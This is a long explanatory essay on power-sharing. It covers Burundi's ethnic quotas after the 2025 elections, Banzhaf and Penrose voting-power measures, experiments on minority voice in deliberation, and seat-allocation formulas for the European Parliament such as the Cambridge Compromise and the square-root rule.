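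Burundi's 2025 elections removed the opposition from parliament. Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana (2026), in *La consolidation de l’autoritarisme à l’épreuve de la fragilité macroéconomique persistante*, report that the CNDD-FDD won every elected seat in the Assembly. Only two of the 25 parties and coalitions that submitted lists had them accepted without reservation. Opposition parties and the Catholic bishops reported ballot-stuffing, but African Union observers praised the calm and the Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints for lack of evidence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Bye-bye Arusha Accords as Burundi solidifies one-party rule* (2025), members of the ruling party's youth wing stood at polling places and pressured voters.

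According to International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025), the Senate elected that July had one Hutu and one Tutsi from each of five provinces, plus three Twa, and the ruling party held all 13 seats. The country had recently merged its 18 provinces into five, which cut the Senate from 39 members to 13 but kept the three Twa seats, so the Twa share rose from 8 per cent to 23 per cent. This has probably not made the Twa powerful, because Twa senators also owe their seats to a process that the ruling party controls.

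### The review of Burundi's quotas

Burundi's constitution set a deadline for reconsidering the ratio, which Lebanon's founders did not do. Article 289 gave the Senate five years from when the new institutions took office in 2020 to assess whether to end or extend the quotas in the executive, legislature and courts. The Senate opened its review on 31 July 2023, and its speaker promised that the aim was not to restore ethnic divisions. Senators held meetings in every province and were then to report within two years. ConstitutionNet's *In Burundi, senate launches evaluation of ethnic quota system* says the president would then decide whether to keep the quotas. Abolishing them would also require a constitutional amendment, which the ruling party has enough seats to pass.

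Burundians disagree about what the quotas are for, and therefore about when they should end. Many in the ruling party want them abolished now, saying they entrench ethnic divisions and prevent appointments on merit. Another argument from the same party is that the quotas are a remedy for the exclusion of Hutu before 2005, which would make them unnecessary once Hutu have their share of posts. The opposition mostly sees them as protection for Tutsi, who may need it for as long as they have reason to fear the state. Counting posts could help settle the argument about Hutu exclusion but could not show that Tutsi are safe.

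The five years ended in 2025, and the ethnic division of the Senate elected that July shows that the quotas were still in use. Raffoul and Ndayiragije thought abolition would largely formalize the minimal influence Tutsi already had, but might also end the mixed parties and alarm Tutsi who see the quotas as one of the last parts of Arusha still in force. They also doubted that Tutsi members of the ruling party would oppose abolition, because votes in parliament are not secret and the party could expel them.

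### How much does the ratio explain?

If overrepresentation alone caused breakdown, Burundi's arrangement should have collapsed before Cyprus's. The last column shows the smaller group's posts per person divided by the larger group's, using approximate population shares.

| Body | Smaller group's share of people | Smaller group's share of posts | Posts per person, compared with larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
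| South Tyrol, public jobs (Italian-speakers) | 27% | 27% | 1.0 times |
| Belgium, cabinet without prime minister | 40% | 50% | 1.5 times |
| Cyprus, House and cabinet | 18% | 30% | 1.8 times |
| Cyprus, army | 18% | 40% | 2.9 times |
| Burundi, cabinet and Assembly | 14% | 40% | 4.0 times |
| Burundi, army | 14% | 50% | 6.1 times |

Cyprus's House favored its minority less than half as strongly as Burundi's Assembly does, yet Cyprus's government broke down after three years, while Burundi's quotas have lasted two decades. More overrepresentation therefore does not always mean more conflict. The comparison does not show that Burundi's ratio is better, since its quotas may have lasted partly because they stopped constraining the ruling party.

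The outside powers differed too. Austria pressed for German-speakers' rights and then accepted a settlement with Italy, and the British and Irish governments came to support the same agreement in Northern Ireland. In Cyprus, Greece and Turkey backed opposing sides. In Burundi, Nelson Mandela led the later talks and set firm deadlines, with the support of regional leaders. Because of these differences, comparing the countries cannot isolate the effect of the number of seats. The ratios were not random either, since leaders who would accept 60:40 in Burundi may already have been readier to stop fighting than leaders who would have refused it.

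Larger samples do not easily solve the problem. Bogaards and colleagues are skeptical of big statistical comparisons in a field that still relies on case studies. Outcomes are also hard to classify. In *Do Multicultural Democracies Really Require PR?* (2006), Stojanovic reviewed seven countries that Lijphart had used as prime examples of consociational democracy and found that only Belgium and Switzerland still qualified. Cyprus and Lebanon had failed, and it was doubtful whether Malaysia was fully democratic. Austria and the Netherlands had moved to ordinary majority government, which seems to be a sign of recovery rather than failure.

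A change of one rule within one country is better evidence. Switzerland elected its lower house by majority voting until 1919 and by proportional representation afterwards. French-speakers made up 22 per cent of Swiss citizens and held 27 per cent of the seats after the 1911 election. Between 1979 and 2007 they made up about 21 per cent and held 23 per cent of the seats. They therefore had at least their share under both systems. Stojanovic attributes this to electoral districts that never crossed the borders of the cantons, most of which have one official language. A study of modern Switzerland alone could easily have attributed it to proportional representation.

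Burundi's 2018 constitution comes closest to such a test among the four cases, because it ended Tutsi members' power to block ordinary laws without taking away any of their seats. This probably had little practical effect, since most of them were already unable to defy the ruling party.

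## Does a share of the seats give the same share of influence?

A group's influence depends on the rule for making decisions as well as on its seats. A group can therefore keep all its seats and still lose its power to block laws, as happened under Burundi's 2018 constitution. Influence also depends on members' attempts to persuade one another before a vote.

### Counting decisive votes

Voting power is how often a member or bloc can change the outcome of a vote. The best-known measure carries the name of John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who wrote about it in the 1960s. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out the same idea in 1946, but most later researchers did not know his work, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*. To find a bloc's power, list every way in which the others could vote and count the cases in which this bloc's vote settles the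 result:

Banzhaf power = combinations of the others' votes in which this bloc is decisive ÷ all combinations of the others' votes

This would be the bloc's chance of being decisive if all the others voted by tossing a coin. Penrose's version gives the same number. It takes the share of votes in which the bloc is on the winning side, subtracts one half, and doubles the result. He subtracted one half because even a powerless bloc is on the winning side half the time by luck.

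In a ten-seat body that decides by simple majority, a proposal needs six votes. If the body divides 7:3 into two blocs, the larger bloc gets its way however the smaller one votes. The larger bloc's power is 1 and the smaller bloc's is 0, although the smaller bloc has 30 per cent of the seats. The powers are the same at 6:4. At 5:5, a proposal passes only if both blocs support it. Each bloc is decisive when the other votes yes, which is half the time, so each has a power of 1/2.

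With three blocs, the results are less obvious. Suppose they hold 50, 30 and 20 of 100 seats, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The second and third blocs together have 50 votes, so only three combinations of blocs can pass a proposal.

| Blocs in favor | Votes | Blocs that could defeat the proposal by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 30 | 80 | Both |
| 50 and 20 | 70 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Only the bloc of 50 |

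The largest bloc is decisive three times and the other two once each. Dividing by the total of five gives shares of power of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The second bloc has 50% more seats than the third but no more power, because all either bloc can do is give the largest bloc its majority.

A small change in seats can greatly change how power is shared. In a 100-seat body that decides by majority, blocs of 49, 31 and 20 seats each have a third of the power, because any two can win together and none can win alone. If two seats move from the second-largest bloc to the largest, the split becomes 51, 29 and 20, and the largest bloc has all the power. Seat share and power can also differ in real parliaments. In a worked example on the Scottish Parliament from Moravian University, the Liberal Democrats have 14 more seats than the Greens but the same power.

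### The same seats under different rules

Changing the number of votes needed to pass a proposal can shift power as much as moving seats can. Here are the blocs of 50, 30 and 20 again.

| Votes needed | Bloc of 50 | Bloc of 30 | Bloc of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 75 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A stricter majority can take power away from a small group, although people often assume it protects one. Here, raising the threshold from 51 to 75 leaves the smallest bloc with no power, because the two larger blocs now need each other and their combined 80 votes are enough without it. The smallest bloc regains its power only when the threshold rises above 80.

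Banzhaf's example was the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He assumed that 16 votes were enough to win. Any two of the three members with the most votes could then pass a measure, and the other three, who represented about 16 per cent of the population, could never affect the result. But the board's rules seem to have required 19 votes. With that threshold, the member with three votes is decisive exactly as often as the member with seven, and the members with one vote have a little power.

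Whether a division of seats is fair to a small group depends on how the body makes decisions. If a proposal needs eight votes out of ten, a bloc with three seats can veto it, just as a bloc with five seats can under a simple majority.

The same share of power can also mean different amounts of power. When all three blocs must agree, each has a third of the power but is decisive in one of the four combinations of the others' votes. In a body where any two of the three can win, each also has a third but is decisive in two of the four. Unanimity gives every group more protection but makes it harder to pass anything. Felsenthal and Machover make a similar point against the Shapley–Shubik index, the main rival to Banzhaf's measure, which reports only shares. Shapley and Shubik thought of power as a share in a prize that the winners divide. This fits a coalition dividing up ministries better than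 a language law, which affects winners and losers alike.

### When groups do not vote as blocs

All these results treat each group as a single voter. At the US constitutional convention in 1787, Luther Martin of Maryland feared that each large state's members of the House of Representatives would vote together and overwhelm the small states. Felsenthal and Machover credit Martin with the first attempt to measure voting power. But this did not happen, because party, region and economic interest divided the members much more than state boundaries did.

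The earlier example of a ten-seat body divided 7:3 can show how much unity matters. Suppose the larger group takes a position on each proposal, for or against with equal probability, and each of its seven members independently follows it with a fixed probability. The three members of the smaller group still vote together.

| Chance that each member of the larger group follows its position | Share of votes that the smaller bloc decides |
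|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 50% (no common position) | 71% |

Three seats give a group no voting power against a united majority but a great deal against a divided one. If everyone else votes independently by coin toss, one member decides 25 per cent of votes, a bloc of two decides 49 per cent and a bloc of three decides 71 per cent, so influence grows almost in line with seats. Penrose found that, in bodies with many voters and no dominant one, the ratio between two voters' power often approaches the ratio between their votes. Proportional seats therefore come closest to giving proportional voting power when members do not vote by group, which is also when a small group has least to fear from being outvoted.

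*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends Banzhaf's measure to partly united teams. The extended measure can be used to calculate, for example, how much more united Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end debate on a bill.

The most disputed part of the theory is its assumption that votes are like coin tosses. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption against American and European election results and rejected it, because elections in large districts are close much less often than they would be if voters tossed coins. Their evidence concerns mass electorates, where it counts against Penrose's square-root rule for weighting delegates, but members of small bodies do not vote at random either. In the body divided 50, 30 and 20, suppose the two larger blocs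 are allies who vote the same way nine times out of ten. The third bloc is decisive only when the largest votes yes and the second votes no, which now happens in 5 per cent of votes instead of 25 per cent. If the third bloc's votes are unrelated to the largest bloc's, the second bloc is still decisive in 25 per cent of votes, five times as often as the third, although the theory gives them equal power.

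The Shapley–Shubik index has the same problem. It assumes that blocs join a coalition one by one in random order, and it scores each bloc by how often its arrival secures the majority. The same three blocs score 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the second and third are still level, because the index does not account for who is allied with whom. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) suggests that this index may suit the EU's council of ministers better than Banzhaf's, since support from some governments makes support from others more likely. *Voting in the European Union* says Banzhaf's index measures potential rather than actual power and is best suited to bodies that vote in blocs and whose alliances shift from issue to issue.

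Someone choosing a seat rule is often right to measure potential power, because the rule will outlast today's alliances. Some results also need no assumption about probabilities, such as the fact that a united bloc of seven outvotes a united bloc of three.

### Who speaks in a small group?

If each member of a five-person committee has one vote, a measure based only on votes treats them all alike. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether men and women in such groups also have an equal voice.

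They recruited 470 students and local residents at two sites in the United States and put them in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned the number of women in each group, from zero to five, and whether the group would decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to agree on the fairest way to redistribute money that its members would then earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The options ranged from keeping what they earned to sharing everything equally. The discussions had no moderator and lasted 25 minutes on average. Each participant had a separate microphone, so the researchers could measure speaking time to the second.

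Multiplying the average woman's speaking time by the number of women gives the women's share of the conversation, which can be compared with their share of the seats.

| Women in the group | Women's share of seats | Women's share of speaking time, majority rule | Women's share of speaking time, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 80% | 82% | 71% |

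Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for about 60 per cent as long as the average man in her group, and women reached their full share of speaking time only when there were four of them. Unanimity helped whoever was outnumbered. One or two women came fairly close to an equal share, and a lone man among four women took 29 per cent of the time, much more than his fifth. Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to the need for every vote under unanimity, which encourages a group to hear from everyone.

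After the discussion, each participant privately named the most influential member of the group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first in 13 per cent of groups under majority rule and 25 per cent under unanimity. Where women were the majority, the figures were 73 and 53 per cent. No woman who was the only one in her group came first under majority rule. People who spoke more were named more often, though the experiment did not assign speaking time at random, so some may have spoken more because the others already deferred to them.

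These results suggest that a panel can help outnumbered members be heard by adopting a rule that makes it harder to pass anything. In Banzhaf's terms, requiring unanimity in a group of five cuts each member's chance of being decisive from 6 in 16 under majority rule to 1 in 16. Yet outnumbered women had a larger share of the conversation when unanimity was required.

### How far does the result extend?

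The experiment is larger than most studies of group discussion, but each combination of rule and gender balance had only six to ten groups. Karpowitz and colleagues predicted that women would do better under majority rule as their numbers grew, but the gap under that rule was largest in groups with three women. They suggest that women may need more than a bare majority, or that this result is noise. They used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the expected direction. The main finding, that the effect of numbers depends on the decision rule, is about 2.5 standard errors from zero and would pass a stricter two-sided test, though some of the smaller differences would not.

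Two follow-up articles use the same experiment, so they help to explain the result but do not replicate it. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that interruptions contributed to women's loss of authority when women were outnumbered under majority rule. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2013) found that whether women raised their distinctive concerns again depended on both how many women were in the group and the decision rule.

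The best recent test comes from Malawi. Clayton, Dulani and colleagues (2025), in *Representation increases women's influence in climate deliberations*, randomly varied the number of women in six-person groups that discussed how to stop villagers from overcutting a shared forest. Members voted privately before and after the discussion. Each woman had more influence when women were a larger share of the group, mainly because men then rated women's influence more highly. Groups with different gender balances also discussed different solutions. But according to a summary by PoliSciData, men and women already wanted similar policies, and the gender balance made no meaningful difference to the groups' final decisions.

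The Malawi experiment, conducted in a very different society and on a different subject, supports the claim that numbers affect influence. It randomized the gender balance but not the decision rule, so it cannot confirm that unanimity reverses the pattern. It also shows that a group can gain influence over a discussion without changing the outcome, as one would expect when the groups want the same thing.

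Neither experiment studied language, religion or ethnicity. Karpowitz and colleagues recruited only white, non-Hispanic participants, because mixing races would have required many more groups, and they say the effects may differ in other populations. They cite experiments with mock juries in which people changed their minds more during discussion when the verdict had to be unanimous, so a unanimity rule may protect any outnumbered side. But unanimity can also put pressure on a lone dissenter to give in. The participants were also strangers who had no organization supporting them. A French-speaking minister in Belgium's consensus cabinet has a party, a staff and a reputation for firmness to protect, and is unlikely to fall silent when outnumbered. The findings probably apply better to panels of ordinary citizens than to cabinets.

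### Reserved seats and extra seats in citizens' panels

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whom Karpowitz and colleagues quote, argues that disadvantaged groups often need more than one member on a panel, even though one is enough in theory to put a group's case. Her reasons include that members of these groups disagree with one another and that a lone voice is easy to overlook.

British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, which met in 2004, shows how small a reserved presence can be. Its organizers drew one man and one woman by lot from each electoral district, 158 people in all. In December 2003 the assembly's chair, Jack Blaney, obtained the provincial cabinet's permission to add two more members to ensure that people of Aboriginal ancestry were represented, according to the assembly's *Citizens' Assembly request approved* (2003). The organizers invited Aboriginal people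 who had already put their names forward to enter a new draw, and picked one man and one woman.

Aboriginal people were a little over 4 per cent of British Columbia's population, so a proportional allocation would have given them about seven of the assembly's 160 seats. They had two, or 1.25 per cent. *Citizens' Assembly gets last members* (2003), from the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, reported that both new members belonged to the Nisga'a nation. The lottery was fair to the people who entered it, but two members could not reflect the differences among the province's roughly 200 First Nations. Craig Henschel, another member, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the assembly reached 95 per cent agreement on its recommendation, so their two votes could not have changed the result. Any influence they had must have come from what they said, which nobody can separate from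 everything else the assembly heard in its eleven months.

A deliberative poll in Australia provides better evidence. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample, bring participants together to discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey the participants again. In February 2001, about 400 people spent three days in Canberra discussing reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. The organizers deliberately overrepresented Indigenous people, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects. They also randomly assigned about half of the non-Aboriginal participants to small groups with Aboriginal members and the rest to groups without any.

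Kim, Fishkin and Luskin (2018), in *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts*, used this to measure the effect of having members of the minority in the room. Among 339 non-Aboriginal participants, those who had talked with Aboriginal members ended up 8 points more supportive of formally acknowledging past wrongs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for teaching Aboriginal history in schools and for government assistance did not clearly differ. Both were already popular, and support for teaching the history averaged 94 by the end, which left little room for it to rise.

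Average support for acknowledgment rose by 15 points over the weekend. About half of the participants were in mixed groups, which raised their support by an extra 8 points, so mixed groups account for roughly 4 of the 15. The other 11 or so points came from other parts of the event, such as the briefing papers, the expert sessions and discussion among non-Aboriginal participants.

A 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria on policy toward the Roma provides similar evidence. Kim and colleagues found that non-Roma participants whose small groups included Roma became 10 points more supportive of government help with housing in Roma ghettos. This evidence is weaker because only 41 of the 230 participants were in groups without Roma, and people in the same small group influence one another. The effect seemed strongest among those who had had bad dealings with Roma before, but that difference could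 easily be due to chance.

In Australia, the researchers could also examine why attitudes changed. Participants in mixed groups were more likely to recognize that Aboriginal people were disadvantaged, and this recognition was linked to greater support for all three policies. Knowing more facts about Aboriginal history was not. If recognizing disadvantage changed attitudes and learning facts did not, even an accurate briefing paper cannot fully replace members of the group. But the study measured only how the majority's views changed. It does not report whether Aboriginal and Roma participants spoke as much as the others or felt listened to.

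These results make the division of members into small groups as important as the total number of seats. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, a survey of recent research, Flanigan and Volić (2026) explain that organizers of citizens' panels usually set quotas that match the population, and that mathematicians now also study how to divide members among discussion tables. Suppose a group makes up 4 per cent of the population and so gets four seats on a panel of 100 that meets at ten tables of ten. If the organizers put the four at separate tables, each is the only member of the group there, as the lone women were in the American experiment, and six tables have no member of the group. If they seat the four in pairs, eight tables have none. Putting two at every table would take 20 seats, five times the group's proportional share.

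Such overrepresentation need not distort the panel's conclusions. Participants in a deliberative poll answer the final survey individually instead of voting together, so organizers can seat 20 members of a small group and still count their answers as 4 per cent of the total. The group then has a larger voice in the discussion but no extra weight in the survey results. If a panel ends with one vote per member, however, the group's extra seats also give it extra votes.

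## Which formulas lie between equal and proportional seats?

The European Parliament gives large countries more seats than small ones, but fewer seats per person. The European Union (EU) calls this degressive proportionality. Germany has 83.5 million people and 96 of the 720 seats, while Malta has 588,000 people and six seats. Each German member represents about 869,000 people and each Maltese member about 98,000. Seats strictly proportional to population would give Germany 133 and Malta one, while an equal split would give every country 26 or 27.

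The EU's treaty sets a minimum of six seats per country, a maximum of 96 and a total of no more than 751. The European Council (2023), made up mainly of national leaders, added two conditions when it settled the current allocation. Before rounding, a member from a larger country must represent more people than a member from a smaller one, and the larger country must be entitled to more seats. These conditions allow a wide range of allocations. If a country of 5 million has ten seats, a country of 10 million may have anything from 11 to 19.

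Governments have settled the seat numbers by bargaining. In 1952 the Parliament's forerunner had 18 members each from Germany, France and Italy, ten each from Belgium and the Netherlands, and four from Luxembourg, and later allocations came from similar deals. The current allocation does not quite meet the EU's definition. On 2026 populations, a Spanish member represents 813,000 people and an Italian member 776,000, although Italy has the larger population. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because a Spanish member would still represent more people if Spain had one more seat and Italy one fewer.

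### The Cambridge Compromise

In January 2011 seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge to design a formula that could replace the bargaining. The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had asked them for one that was durable, transparent and impartial to politics. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, describes the result:

seats = 5 + (population ÷ divisor), rounded up, but never more than 96

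The divisor is the same for every country, and officials adjust it until the seats add up to the size of the Parliament. In 2011 it would have been 819,000. Sweden, with 9.34 million people, would have been entitled to 5 + 11.4 = 16.4 seats, rounded up to 17. Malta's 5.5 seats would have been rounded up to 6. Germany would have had 105 seats without the cap.

The five base seats treat countries as equals, as international law does, and the remaining seats treat citizens as equals. The US Electoral College is similar, since each state has two electors for its senators plus one for each of its seats in the House of Representatives. The Cambridge group considered curved formulas, which fit the existing allocation better, but found them arbitrary and harder to explain. It also considered six base seats with rounding to the nearest whole number, but under that formula Malta would have gained a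 seventh seat if its population had grown by only 8,000.

The main losers were the medium-sized countries. Sweden would have lost three of the 20 seats it had at the time. Portugal, Hungary and the Czech Republic would each have lost four of their 22, while France would have gained 11. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) found the same pattern when it compared the formula with the 2014 allocation, and called the losses a major political obstacle.

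Governments never voted on the formula, because the Parliament has to propose any new allocation and its committee set the formula aside. Members proposed 138 amendments, and the committee offered instead to discuss a formula with the European Council. Some members objected that a proper formula would have reproduced the existing pattern of seats. Grimmett replied that the committee had asked for a fresh approach, and that mathematics should not be used to make political deals look legitimate. He also calculated that the curved formulas would approach the Cambridge formula as more countries joined, so only bargaining could preserve the medium-sized countries' advantage.

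Governments would probably have rejected it anyway, because a new allocation needs their unanimous agreement. With 720 seats and 2026 populations, the formula (with a divisor of about 765,000) would still take seats from 18 of the 27 countries and add seats only for France, Spain, Italy and Cyprus. France would rise from 81 seats to 96, level with Germany, which has 14 million more people.

Mathematicians have tried to reduce the losses. *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim, 2011) keeps the five base seats but raises each population to a power below one before sharing out the rest. This shrinks large populations more than small ones. Raising the power towards one at successive elections would gradually move the Parliament to the original formula. *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) instead gives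 each country five seats plus one for every 890,000 people, rounded up, but never fewer than it already has.

EU governments have also avoided taking seats from any country, without adopting a formula. When Britain left, they redistributed 27 of its 73 seats so that no remaining country lost any. For the 2024 election they added 15 more. Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716-seat chamber for 2024-2029 legislature* noted that the Parliament's own plan had left the seats of overrepresented countries untouched. Lebanon's politicians also added seats to avoid losses after the civil war, but the EU can add only 31 more before it reaches its legal limit.

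The European Council asked the European Parliament to propose a permanent method for allocating its seats by the end of 2026. In a January 2024 draft report, the Parliament's constitutional committee acknowledged that the Parliament had never proposed one, despite repeated requests. The committee heard three proposals that February. According to Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament*, one amendment to the draft praised a power-weighted formula for protecting the representation of medium-sized countries, which had the most to lose from the Cambridge Compromise.

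### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose's rule starts instead from one person's chance of deciding a vote. Suppose each group votes by majority, and its delegate then casts all the group's votes together in the shared body. A person's vote decides the final outcome only if it decides the group's vote and the group's votes decide the result in the shared body.

A person decides the group's vote when everyone else splits evenly. If people vote as though tossing coins, this happens half the time in a group of three, when the other two disagree. In a group of five, the other four split two against two in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5 per cent. The chance is about 8 per cent in a group of 101 and 4 per cent in a group of 401, so making a group four times as large roughly halves the chance.

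This happens because coin tosses tend to balance out. In n tosses, the number of heads usually falls within about half of √n of the middle. Roughly √n different results therefore share most of the probability, and an exact tie gets about one part in √n:

chance of deciding the group's vote ≈ 0.8 ÷ √n

The chance is about 1 in 1,250 for a group of 1 million people, 1 in 5,000 for a group of 16 million and 1 in 10,000 for a group of 64 million. A member of the largest group has one-eighth the chance of a member of the smallest. To make up for this, the largest group needs eight times as much power in the shared body as the smallest, and 64 times as much would overcompensate.

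If seats are allocated by the square root of population, groups of 64 million, 16 million and 1 million people get seats in the ratio 8:4:1. In a body of 39 seats, they get 24, 12 and 3, which lies between the equal split of 13 each and the proportional split of 31, 8 and 0. The smallest group has eight times as many seats per person as the largest. The Cambridge formula without its cap would allocate 23, 10 and 6 seats, giving the smallest group three more than the square-root formula does and the middle group two fewer.

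In the European Parliament, the square-root rule would give the largest countries fewer seats than the Cambridge formula would, and medium-sized countries more. Malta would have six seats under both. The table uses 2026 populations and 720 seats.

| Country | People (millions) | Seats now | Exact proportion, rounded | Cambridge formula | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.5 | 96 | 133 | 96 | 72 |
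| France | 69.1 | 81 | 110 | 96 | 65 |
| Poland | 36.3 | 53 | 58 | 53 | 47 |
| Sweden | 10.6 | 21 | 17 | 19 | 26 |
| Bulgaria | 6.4 | 17 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Latvia | 1.8 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Malta | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

### Seats and power under the square-root rule

Penrose's argument is about power, and seats in the ratio 8:4:1 do not guarantee power in that ratio. If the groups vote as blocs and 20 of the 39 votes are enough to win, the large group wins every vote with its 24 seats, just as it would with 31. Requiring 25 votes gives the three groups 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the power on Banzhaf's measure. Requiring 28 leaves the small group with no power. No threshold produces power in the ratio 8:4:1, because three blocs can combine in too few ways.

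The rule works better with many groups, where power tends to follow voting weight more closely. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski designed a version for the EU's Council of Ministers, where each government casts its country's votes as a block. Their "Jagiellonian Compromise", examined in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018), combines square-root weights with a specially calculated threshold. Poland's leaders pressed for square-root weights during the negotiations over the Lisbon Treaty in 2007. Kurz, Maaser and Napel remark in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) that politicians invoked Penrose when it suited their interests. Square-root weights would have served Poland's interests by giving it about two-thirds of Germany's weight, although its population is less than half as large.

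Governments chose a double majority instead. Most Council decisions now need the support of 55 per cent of the countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's people. The first requirement counts countries equally and the second counts them by population, so the rule combines parity and proportional allocation without using a formula between the two.

Penrose's argument does not apply to a body whose members vote separately, such as the European Parliament, where members from one country belong to different parties and often oppose one another. If each group's members divide as its people do, proportional seats give the same result as a vote by the whole population, and every person has the same influence. Using square roots in such a body therefore requires a different argument. Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, suggests that square-root seats would let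 small and medium-sized countries send members from a wider range of national parties. EU-wide party lists would then correct the parties' seat totals so that every vote counted equally towards their strength.

### How divided is each group?

Penrose wanted people to have equal power. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, asked which weights would bring people the largest total benefit.

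Suppose everyone has the same amount at stake, and a group of 100 people splits 54 to 46. A delegate who votes with the majority pleases 54 people and disappoints 46, a net gain of eight. That vote should count as much as one cast for eight people who all agree. A constitution cannot set new weights for every decision, so each group's weight should match its majority's average lead.

This lead depends on how opinion varies within the group. If people decide by tossing coins, the average lead is about eight for 100 people and about 16 for 400. A group four times as large therefore deserves only twice the weight, which is Penrose's rule. If the members of each group always agree, the lead equals the group's size, and weights should be proportional to population.

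Most groups are somewhere between these extremes. Barberà and Jackson represent them as collections of clusters, where people in the same cluster always agree and different clusters form their opinions independently. With a large number of equal clusters, the formula is:

average lead ≈ 0.8 × people in the group ÷ √(number of clusters)

If every country has the same number of clusters, larger countries have larger clusters. The square root of the number of clusters is then the same for all countries, and the best weights are proportional to population. If clusters are the same size everywhere, like villages of 1,000 people, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights are proportional to the square root of population. For the 39 seats, the first assumption gives 31, 8 and 0, and the second gives 24, 12 and 3.

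So the choice between these formulas depends partly on whether a larger country contains more independent opinions or just larger camps. Larger camps seem more likely where a few national parties and news outlets shape opinion, and this favors proportional weights.

### Decisions on a scale

These models cover votes between two options, but governments often choose a point on a scale, such as the size of a subsidy or a limit on emissions. In Kurz and colleagues' model of such decisions, each delegate takes the position of the middle person in their group, with half the group wanting less and half wanting more. The body then adopts the position of the middle delegate, counting each delegate by voting weight.

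A person determines the result if they are the middle person in their group and their delegate is the middle one in the body. In a group of n people, the chance of being the middle person is 1 in n. But if people's opinions are independent, the middle position in a large group varies less from one issue to the next. Its delegate is therefore more often near the center, and the chance of being the middle delegate rises with √n as well as with weight:

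influence of one person ≈ weight × √n ÷ n = weight ÷ √n

Equal influence again requires weights in line with the square root of population, but here the reason is that large groups benefit from having moderate delegates.

That benefit disappears when people in a group think alike. If national events shift everyone in a country in the same direction, and such shifts are equally common in large and small countries, a large country's delegate is no more likely than a small country's to be near the center. The √n then drops out of the formula, each person's influence becomes weight ÷ n, and equal influence requires nearly proportional weights.

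Very small shared shifts in opinion are enough to make fair weights nearly proportional to population. In a group of 1 million people with independent opinions, chance moves the middle position by only about 0.1 per cent of the typical spread between individuals. A shared shift of 1 per cent of that spread is much larger. If opinions follow a bell curve and the body has many groups, that shift raises the fair ratio of weights between a group of 64 million and a group of 1 million from 8:1 to more than 63:1. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2017), the published version of the study, describes the square-root finding as "fragile".

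### When extra wins are worth less

If people in a group tend to agree, the arguments so far lead back to proportional weights. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2013) offers a reason for degressive weights that does not require independent opinions. It assumes that people gain less from each further increase in how often they get their way. For example, someone who already wins nine votes out of ten may care much less about winning the tenth than someone who wins five cares about winning a sixth.

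Suppose the three groups of 64, 16 and 1 million vote as blocs, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. With proportional seats, the large group always gets its way, and each of the others does so only when it agrees with the large group, which is half the time. With equal seats, any two groups can outvote the third, so each group gets its way in three votes out of four.

If every win is worth the same, proportional seats are better. They give 64 million people a success rate of 100 per cent and 17 million a rate of 50 per cent, an average of about 90 per cent. Parity gives everyone 75 per cent, which is 25 percentage points less for the 64 million and 25 more for the 17 million. Parity produces more total benefit only if raising a person's success rate from 50 to 75 per cent is worth more than about 3.8 times as much as raising it from 75 to 100.

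Koriyama and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The best weight for a group is proportional to:

people in the group × value to each of them of a slightly higher success rate

In their model, people in larger groups succeed at least as often as people in smaller ones, so an extra win is worth no more to them. Larger groups should therefore get no more weight per person than smaller ones, and less if their members succeed more often and each extra win is worth less than the last. The formula gives proportional weights if extra wins never lose value, and equal weights if the only aim is to help whoever succeeds least often. Degressive weights lie between these two results.

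The assumption resembles the common one in economics that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. It can also express a dislike of inequality, for people who think a constitution should help those who lose most often. Either way, the theorem partly accounts for stakes without anyone measuring them for each decision, because it assumes that people who usually lose have more to gain from the next win.

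But it does not show how quickly the value of winning falls, so it gives no basis for choosing between the Cambridge formula, the square-root rule and the Parliament's present seats. Koriyama and colleagues also note that the exact weights are hard to calculate, because they depend on success rates that depend on the weights. Some decisions may even be more valuable together, as when sanctions work only if governments adopt several measures. Koriyama and colleagues suggest treating such linked votes as one decision.

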